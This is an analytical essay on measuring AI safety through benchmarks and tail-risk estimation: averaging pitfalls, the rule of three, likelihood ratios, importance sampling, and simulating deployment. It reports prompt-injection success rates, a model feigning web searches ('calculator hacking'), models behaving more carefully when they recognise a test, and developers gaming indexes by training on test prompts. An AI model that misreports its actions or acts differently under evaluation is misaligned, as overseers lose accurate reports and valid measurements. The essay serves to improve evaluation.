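The arithmetic mean is vulnerable because it lets large gains on a few tasks make up for a deficit everywhere else. If a model's average is Δ points behind the leader's on m tasks, the developer sorts the tasks by how much the model could gain, from G₁ down, and trains on the first k, where k is the smallest number for which

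G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ.

Suppose the leader scores 75% on each of 24 tasks and the developer's model scores 50%. The total deficit is 600 points. Raising the model to a perfect score on one task adds 50 points, so the developer can close the gap with 12 tasks. This is much harder when the index uses win rates. If the leader beats 95% of its rivals on every task and the model beats half of its own, the deficit is 1,080 points. Coming first on a task still adds only 50 points, so the developer needs 22 tasks.

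The comparison is somewhat unfair to the arithmetic mean. When the researchers adjusted for how much each model could usefully improve under each rule, the mean came second to win rates on both sets of tests, so its weakness partly comes from a few tasks on which models had a lot to gain. Assuming perfect scores also favours the developer, since real training on leaked tasks may help less and may harm performance elsewhere.

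Win rates depend on which models are compared, so they are not an easy solution for a safety index, and sealed test items are a better defence. In 2025, Stanford's HELM project chose average scores over win rates for a new capability leaderboard, partly because win rates depend on the comparison set.

On safety tests, the most room for improvement is where the model behaves worst. The easiest way to raise an average is therefore to train on the prompts in those tests, which may hide the most serious problems instead of fixing them.

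A company that publishes a whistleblowing policy to improve its grade on the AI Safety Index has done something useful if it follows the policy. Reviewers found Meta's policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Checking conduct as well as documents makes an index harder to game, but it gives the reviewers' judgement more influence over the grades.

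### The dispute over single scores

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to publish composite indexes. The OECD describes two camps, aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators believe that a summary number can capture something real, and that it attracts media coverage and hence policymakers' attention. A single score is also easier to understand than dozens of separate ones, and it makes it easier to track progress and hold someone responsible for a lack of it. Non-aggregators would stop at a well-chosen set of separate scores because they consider any set of weights arbitrary. The OECD adds that an index can hide serious failings, encourage simplistic conclusions and be used to support a policy that people already favour.

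The claim that an overall grade attracts attention is plausible. The Future of Life Institute lists coverage of the previous edition of its index in *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *Nature*, among others. A headline about a C+ is easier to write than one about 37 indicators, though the coverage doesn't prove that the overall grade was what interested journalists.

Critics of combining scores have a better argument than that the weights are arbitrary. The AI Safety Index's firmest conclusion is that three companies are ahead of the other six in every domain, which anyone can see in the table of domain grades without calculating an average. The overall score adds the most information where the domains disagree, as they do for Meta and Alibaba Cloud, but there the order depends on the weights. Regulators and developers need the separate scores in any case.

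Withholding the index wouldn't stop people from combining the scores. Readers who see six grades will tend to average them or remember only the most striking one, and a journalist may publish a ranking without explaining how it works. A published index at least has weights that critics can examine and change. Some objections to the index also apply to separate scores. For instance, the institute doesn't directly grade how well companies protect their models from theft because companies rarely disclose this, and dropping the overall score wouldn't fill that gap.

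On balance, an index for the public seems worth publishing if the separate scores are equally prominent and each rank comes with a range. The Future of Life Institute already publishes the domain grades. It could add the exact domain scores and each reviewer's grades, anonymized, so that others could calculate how much the ranking depends on the panel.

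## How averages hide rare severe failures

Suppose a battery has 20 categories of harmful request with 500 prompts in each. A model fails on 10% of the weapons prompts and never fails in the other 19 categories. That is 50 failures in 10,000 prompts, so its average safety score is 99.5%. A model that fails on 0.5% of the prompts in every category gets the same score, though it is one-twentieth as likely to help with a weapons request.

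Each easy category the developer adds dilutes the failure further. With 100 categories of the same size, the first model would score 99.9% safe. Scoring a model by its worst category, or setting a floor for each category, would catch the problem.

Dilution also makes a regression harder to detect. Suppose every category has a failure rate of 1%, and in a new model one of them rises to 3%. The expected number of failures in the whole battery rises from 100 to 110, about one standard deviation, and a test on the total at the 5% level would detect this only 23% of the time. In that category, the expected number rises from 5 to 15. Even with a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories, testing each category separately would detect the change about 74% of the time.

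The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a mild real example of this. Anthropic reports that on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success overall. The figure was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. For a customer who wants the model to operate a desktop, the relevant rate is about four times the overall figure. That rate is a rough estimate, because the whole benchmark recorded only five successful attacks in about 7,100 attempts.

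### Attempts and scenarios

An average also depends on whether the evaluator counts attempts or scenarios. In the coding test described earlier, with 200 attempts per scenario and no injection detectors, the first version of the attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

The successes were concentrated in some scenarios. If all 40 had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts on each at a 2.68% success rate would have broken nearly all of them. Instead, the attacker broke 27, succeeding in about 4% of attempts on those, and failed every attempt on the other 13. With the detectors on, the overall success rate fell to 0.39% and the number of broken scenarios fell to 11. The detectors therefore cut successful attempts by 85%, but broken scenarios by only 59%.

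Counting successful attempts can rank models differently from counting the scenarios in which an attack succeeded. In a computer-use test with 14 scenarios, the attacker succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and five times against Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 looks safer by the first count, but Opus 5 looks safer by the second. Anthropic rightly treats the difference in attempts as noise.

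The share of attempts is the natural measure of harm that ordinary users run into by accident. The share of scenarios is more relevant for a persistent attacker, but it means little without the number of attempts, because more attempts can only raise it. Anthropic argues that its coding test is harsher than real conditions, since the attacker trained on the test scenarios and real attackers who try repeatedly risk being caught. That is a fair reason not to read 27 out of 40 as a forecast, but 2.68% isn't a forecast either. Opus 5.5, which replaced Opus 5 later in September, did about as well or better on every prompt-injection test that Anthropic reported.

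A count of failed prompts can also be mistaken for a count of failed responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the share of bad responses could be anything from 0.24% to 1.2%. The card doesn't give this share, which is the rate that matters for deployment because users receive individual responses.

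### Grading how bad a failure is

Counting failed attempts or failed scenarios treats every failure alike, as do most safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

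Severity matters most for agents, whose actions can range from saving a useless file to giving a stranger access to private documents. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agents' actions on a seven-level scale, from least to most severe: no harm, attempts that a control blocked, reversible effects on the user alone, irreversible effects on the user alone, effects on other people, actions that give someone new access, and chains of harmful actions that get worse.

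In tests on GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, one defence lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, while the number of episodes in the top two severity levels rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the remaining attacks became more dangerous. But there were only 50 episodes with the defence and 50 without, so chance could easily explain both changes.

A single episode under a second defence makes a better case for grading severity. The measured success rate fell from 40% to zero with this defence, but in that episode the agent still caused an effect outside the user's account, by a route the benchmark's success check didn't cover.

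Grading severity can also reveal improvements. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that models trained to give safe partial answers fail less often and less severely than models trained to refuse. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) grades prompts and responses on four levels. In their sample, 61% of responses were less harmful than the prompt, 36% were at the same level and 3% were worse. A pass/fail score can't distinguish a response that tones down an extreme request from one that makes a mild request worse.

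OpenAI's severity scale combines the severity of the content with the likelihood of real harm. Under the paper's definitions, an answer with a catastrophic worst case but an extremely low likelihood of harm fits both the lowest grade and the highest. Giving it the lowest grade would hide the kind of failure that severity grading is meant to expose.

AI judges may also be least reliable when grading the most severe episodes. Owiredu-Ashley had three models grade 188 episodes and compared their grades with those from a fixed set of rules. The grades matched in 86% to 97% of cases, but half of the episodes involved no harm. All three judges graded every escalating chain two levels too low. There were only a handful of chains, but the result is a good reason for people to read every episode a judge calls serious, not just those given the top grade.

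### Expected loss and the worst outcomes

Once failures have grades, the evaluator can give each grade a loss. The expected loss per response is

E[L] = Σ pⱼ × sⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of responses with a failure of grade j and sⱼ is the loss from one such failure. This is the earlier formula for expected harm, applied to grades of failure instead of types of request. A severity-weighted failure rate is the same quantity on another scale. It counts the worst kind of failure as 1 and milder kinds as fractions.

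Expected loss is still an average, so many small failures can equal one disaster. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, looks only at the worst outcomes. With n losses sorted from largest to smallest, and k equal to a share q of n, it is

CVaR = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ) / k.

Suppose two models each give 10,000 responses. Model 1 has 500 minor failures with a loss of 1 each, and Model 2 has four severe failures with a loss of 100 each.

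| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 5% | 0.04% | Model 2 |
| Expected loss | 0.05 | 0.04 | Model 2 |
| Severity-weighted rate | 0.05% | 0.04% | Model 2 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1 | 4 | Model 1 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 1 | 40 | Model 1 |

The mean loss over the worst share of responses adds information beyond expected loss only if that share is smaller than the failure rate of at least one model. The worst 10% of each model's responses include all its failures, so the means are 0.5 and 0.4 and the ranking is the same as for expected loss. But a small share leaves little data. The figure of 40 for Model 2 is based on four failures, and another sample could easily contain two or seven.

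The result also depends on the losses. If a severe failure has a loss of 150 instead of 100, Model 2 has the higher expected loss. The ranking by the worst 1% is more stable here because it holds as long as a severe failure is more than 25 times as bad as a minor one.

### Where the losses come from

Assigning the losses is the hard part. Averaging the level numbers is simplest, but it assumes the levels are evenly spaced. On Owiredu-Ashley's scale, with levels from 0 to 6, six blocked attempts that did nothing would count as much as one escalating chain.

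Yu and colleagues instead measure harm in money, roughly estimating what copyright violations might cost a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply a few million queries a year by a failure rate of about 1%, the share of conversations that involve a jailbreak (1%), the share of alleged infringements that reach court (0.1%) and a typical damages award of about $31,600, which gives about $10,000 a year. But awards in US copyright cases mostly range from about $345 to $2.9 million, so the estimate could be anywhere from about $100 to $1 million depending on which award the evaluator picks.

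The typical award also understates the expected loss. The $31,600 figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the largest awards. If awards roughly follow a lognormal distribution, their ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the expected loss is over $100,000. Yu and colleagues say they want to estimate exposure under typical conditions, which is reasonable, but they label the result an expected value. Most of the true expected value comes from a few enormous awards, so their calculation is also an average that leaves out rare severe cases.

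The loss from a copyright violation is easy to estimate because courts set damages for each one. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted weapons, and people also disagree about how severe lesser harms are. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of failures at each severity level, so that readers can apply their own estimates of the loss from each failure.

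### The rule of three

None of these measures helps if the sample contains no failures, because the loss assigned to each failure is then multiplied by zero. If Model 2 had given 2,000 responses instead of 10,000, there would have been a 45% chance that none of them was a severe failure, in which case the model would have looked perfect.

A clean result still limits how high the true rate can plausibly be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

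(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on medical trials. After 1,000 clean prompts, the bound is about 0.3%, so the result is compatible with 3,000 failures per million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that.

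The 3/n bound is easy to misuse in a large battery. If 20 categories of 500 prompts each show no failures, the pooled 10,000 prompts limit the average failure rate to 0.03%. But all the remaining risk could be in one category, whose failure rate could then be as high as 0.6%, the same bound that its 500 prompts give alone. If a developer tests 20 categories and reports only those with no failures, the Bonferroni correction raises the bound for each from 3/n to about 6/n. A judge that misses half of all failures also doubles the bound.

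Kaur compares eight public test suites with this standard. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to bound a rate at 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. The largest consists of 2,100 multiple-choice questions about safety rather than attempts to get harmful answers. Kaur acknowledges that the suites measure different things, so the comparison covers only their size.

Applying test results to real use also assumes that the test prompts resemble real requests. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This isn't surprising, since most users aren't attacking the model. It matters more whether the prompts resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. Without some link between test and deployment,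 a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in use.

Where a link is plausible, the evaluator can multiply the upper bound by the severity of the failure. If a failure would cost $1 million, 1,000 clean prompts are compatible with an expected loss of up to $3,000 per request of that kind, which is a much more useful figure for a severe harm than the observed loss of zero.

### How much a clean result should change beliefs

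An upper bound shows what a clean result doesn't exclude. Kaur's July 2026 analysis asks how far the result should move someone's opinion. It compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate p and an acceptable rate r × p, where r is usually one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one. For n clean trials it is

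Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

Finding no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set, hardly distinguishes an elevated failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000. A model with the elevated rate would still produce no failures 59% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the elevated rate to the acceptable one is 0.77, so someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 44%.

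To reach a target likelihood ratio τ, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

clean trials. With r at one half, this gives the following sample sizes:

| Effect of a clean result on the odds of the elevated rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divides them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
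| Divides them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Zero failures in 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000. Kaur sensibly argues that safety benchmarks have some value, because even a modest one can support a real claim about common failures.

The target, τ, depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds of the elevated rate are O, then τ = 1/(L × O). A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds needs to divide the odds by 100. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that takes 9,204 clean prompts.

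Solving the formula for the rate gives the lowest rate that a fixed number of trials can address. With 100,000 trials, a clean result can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur calls this limit an impossibility theorem and argues that, for rates below it, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

The word "impossibility" makes the boundary sound more fixed than it is. Requiring the trials to divide the odds by 10, instead of halving them, raises it to 4.6 in 100,000. If the odds only have to be halved but the alternative is a model that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, it drops to 0.7 in 100,000. The number of trials matters most. With 4,100 independent trials, the number of sessions in Anthropic's behavioral audit, the boundary for halving the odds is about 1 in 3,000. Kaur doesn't claim that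 any particular harm falls below the boundary, because nobody has measured the rates well enough.

### Clean results against single failures

It seems obvious that one observed failure should count for more than a clean result. Kaur shows that this isn't always true. For exactly one failure in n trials, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹.

For 520 prompts, with r at one half, the two ratios are:

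| Elevated rate | Clean result | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

Ratios below 1 favour the acceptable rate and ratios above 1 favour the elevated one. The two results are equally strong at a rate of about

ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)],

which is 1.33 in 1,000 here. Above that rate the clean result is the stronger evidence, and below it the failure is.

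This is less surprising than it sounds, because in the top two rows one failure is also evidence for the acceptable rate. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favors the acceptable rate. A clean result and a single failure support opposite hypotheses, with the clean result being the stronger evidence, only when the elevated rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000. Kaur states where a single failure switches from favoring one hypothesis to favoring the other, but the headline claim that a clean result can outweigh a failure is easy to misread without that detail.

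At very low failure rates, one failure at most doubles the odds, because both hypotheses allow for occasional failures. But if the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, a reproduced failure from a procedure with a 1% false-positive rate multiplies the odds by up to 100, while a clean result barely changes them. For help with a weapon, this may well be the more important question, and a single transcript of the model giving that help can settle it even after thousands of clean transcripts have left it open.

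### Independence, and what reweighting can't do

All of these formulas assume approximately independent trials. Near-copies of a prompt violate that assumption and make a clean result weaker evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. Under a beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for such cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 1.2%.

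The assumption matters even more for red-teaming, where a person or program searches for harmful behaviour and adapts to each response. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial, and counting it as 100 would greatly exaggerate the evidence. But a single campaign can still provide strong evidence. Kaur gives an example in which a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, it reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators should therefore try the same methods on models known to be acceptable, because a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough.

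Kaur uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to show that rescoring or aggregating test results can't increase the evidence in them. Severity weights, minimums and geometric means are all calculated from the same recorded outcomes, so they can't recover a failure that never occurred in the sample. A hierarchical model can use information from other tests, but only by assuming that their failure rates are related.

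Evaluators can collect more evidence by using a more sensitive judge. A judge that also flags partial help with a weapon will record more events per 1,000 prompts, which may make the rate high enough for the test to detect, but it then measures a milder failure than the one of real concern. Sampling each prompt repeatedly can also help. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that a model that seems safe on a prompt may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer, which would occur when enough people use it. For failures too rare for ordinary sampling, evaluators can extrapolate from more common events or use importance sampling, which produces the rare cases more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also addresses such failures.

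## Estimating failure rates too small to observe directly

If a model gives some harmful answer once in a million responses, a test with 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing it. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would give about 100 such answers in that time. Evaluators can estimate rates this low from much smaller tests, but each method relies on an assumption that is hard to check.

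### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An answer is either harmful or not, but the probability that a prompt leads to a harmful answer can be anything from 0 to 1, so evaluators can see which prompts come closest to causing a failure even if none has occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, calls this probability the elicitation probability and forecasts how high it will be for the worst prompt in a deployment up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

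The evaluator first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the method assumes that among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

This is the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that the maximum of a large sample often follows. The evaluator fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

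ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a,

and converting it back gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts also divides −ln p by 1.5, the forecast elicitation probability is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

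Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. For most of the forecasts, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are averaged in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

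| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a high threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and mistaking one in a trillion for one in a billion hardly matters. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers and checked them for useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, likely because the probabilities were large enough to measure well.

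Even a perfect line leaves the forecast uncertain, because the worst prompt in a deployment varies by chance. In the example above, the worst of 100,000 prompts would have an elicitation probability between 0.6% and 12% in 95% of deployments. Jones and colleagues don't give uncertainty estimates for their forecasts, which is a serious gap for anyone comparing a forecast with a limit.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace the forecast error to several sources. Noise in the few top scores affects every model, and the true tail may curve away from the line. The most dangerous source is a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test, since the line then describes only the common kinds and the forecast is too low. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive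 word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, it was too low only 34% of the time, perhaps because a single set of instructions had generated all the prompts on each topic, making them more alike than real ones.

### Training a model to have a forecastable tail

A better forecaster won't help if the common prompts contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest scores in the deployment set from the test set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

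In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest, so a test set of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87% of the time. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and correcting the forecast afterwards each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. The advantage was less clear for an agent that had to avoid traps in a simple grid world, where the factor was 14, compared with 15 from training the agent to perform better.

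A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this, and without changing the split, the highest probability of leaking a new password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main version of the training blocks changes that would raise a risk score. It made leaks far less likely, but its first runs on the toxic prompts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, reduced the squared error by factors of only 4.4 on passwords and 3.2 on toxic prompts.

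The score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none. That is reassuring for this game, but like any test, a forecast stops being an independent check once it is used in training. The training also needs a deployment-sized set of prompts, so it makes most sense when a developer expects to make many similar forecasts.

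### Importance sampling

Extrapolation varies the prompt. Importance sampling, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies it, keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model answers it harmfully. The evaluator draws k answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then gets a weight that corrects for the alteration:

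rate ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give answer xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time, 500 samples from the altered model contain about 250 harmful answers. Their average weight is 1/5,000, so the estimate is about 1 in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

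The researchers tested this on 313 harmful requests and five fairly small open models. Their estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. Such low rates are common. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries.

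The method fails if the altered copy rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original gives. Suppose the original gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 10,000, half of them of this kind, and the copy gives this kind once in 100,000 samples. In 99.5% of runs of 500 samples, this kind won't appear and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, a single such answer with a weight of 5 will push the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times too high. The estimate is correct only on average over many runs.

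Judge errors can distort the estimate similarly. In this example, an acceptable answer typically has a weight of about 2, because the original model nearly always gives acceptable answers and the copy does so only half the time. If the judge wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in a sample of 500, the estimated failure rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times the true rate. The paper also reports a few estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low to confirm with its 10,000 direct samples.

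### Models seen only through their outputs

Importance sampling in this form requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, from September 2026, describes a method called RareTrap that needs only prompts and responses. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If F₁ to Fₘ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

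P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

The researchers used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, writes at least 6,000 tokens in response to a random prompt:

1. They ran 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 492 tokens.
2. They made random changes to the prompts behind those responses, keeping a change only if the new response also reached 492 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts of this kind.
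3. They repeated this with the longest tenth of each new group, which raised the threshold to 1,022 and then 2,243 tokens.
4. In the last group, about 23.3% of responses reached 6,000 tokens.

The estimated failure rate from 3,700 responses is 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. Plain sampling of the same number of responses would produce about one failure on average, and often none.

The search needs a failure that gets worse by degrees. A response has to pass 1,000 tokens before it reaches 6,000, but a model that refuses every weapons request until it meets one particular phrase shows no partial failures to guide the search. The paper tests only overlong and repetitive responses. In four comparisons, its average estimates agreed with direct sampling, but the researchers do not claim that the method is proven accurate at much lower rates.

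The random prompts are also very different from real ones. Each consists of 40 text fragments picked at random from the vocabulary of a chosen model, usually a small one. Using a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. The researchers say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often users will see the behaviour.

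### Simulating deployment

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimate how often users will see a behaviour by using past ChatGPT conversations, which they can access because they work at OpenAI. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. A judge model checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of responses showing each kind is its forecast rate. After release, the same judge measures the real rate.

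The median forecast error across several releases was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

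For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates barely changed. Developers most need to know about large changes, and in the eleven categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in eight.

The method still relies on direct sampling, which yields too few failures to estimate low rates precisely. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a million simulated responses would contain about five failures, and an observed count of five is compatible with an expected count anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7.

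Williams and colleagues also tried to show that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate. This is a multiple testing problem with an unknown number of tests. They assumed there were at most ten new kinds and allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each, a Bonferroni correction that keeps the total chance of missing any to at most 5%. They also assumed that their audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 samples of real traffic. They found no new kinds, which under these assumptions rules out any with a rate above about 0.003%. This threshold depends heavily on the second assumption, and would be about 0.01% if the audit needed 50 occurrences to detect a pattern.

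### Which prompts does the estimate describe?

The four estimates answer different questions, so their numbers aren't comparable:

| Method | Prompts the estimate refers to | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail extrapolation | more prompts from the same source as the test | up to 1,000 times the size of the test |
| Importance sampling | one exact prompt | rates near 1 in 10,000 |
| RareTrap | random strings from one model's vocabulary | rates near 1 in 5,000 |
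| Deployment simulation | recent ChatGPT conversations | rates near 1 in 200,000 |

The narrowest kind of estimate covers one exact prompt, and rewording that prompt can change the failure rate greatly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used a model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated rate for the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million for the original wording to 19% for the worst rewording. The paper then used the rates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results. But rewordings of the same request could be in both groups, so this doesn't show that the prediction would work for new kinds of request.

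Deployment simulation uses the most realistic prompts, but it doesn't cover all of them. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic, conversations with attachments, and users who don't share their data. People who plan to misuse a model may well prefer some of those channels. Outside evaluators can't use private conversations, so they have to rely on public ones. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough check.

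All these estimates can become wrong when users start sending different prompts. Suppose ordinary prompts cause a failure once in a million times, and one prompt in 10,000 is an attack that works 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is about 2 in a million. If someone publishes a better attack, so that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and 10% of them work, the rate rises about fiftyfold although the model is the same. A determined attacker can also search for the wording most likely to cause a failure and repeat it, instead of drawing prompts at random. A prompt that works once in 10,000 times on average has a 63% chance of working at least once in 10,000 tries.

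Small differences between test and deployment prompts affect extrapolations more than averages. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. When their test set contained only the mildest family of password attacks and the deployment set contained the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled.

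Extrapolation also goes wrong when a model behaves more carefully because it recognises a test, since the scores it starts from are then too low. Importance sampling corrects for the alteration to the model but not for a prompt that looks like a test. Deployment simulation handles this problem best. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations. Realistic simulation is harder for agents because their tools have to return believable results, although OpenAI's simulated tools eventually fooled a judge model about half the time.

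### Tail estimates in a battery summary

A summary that reports a tail estimate should give the set of prompts it applies to, an interval, and the lowest failure rate at which anyone has checked the method. If a direct test found no failures, the summary should also report the upper bound from the rule of three, which doesn't depend on the shape of the tail.

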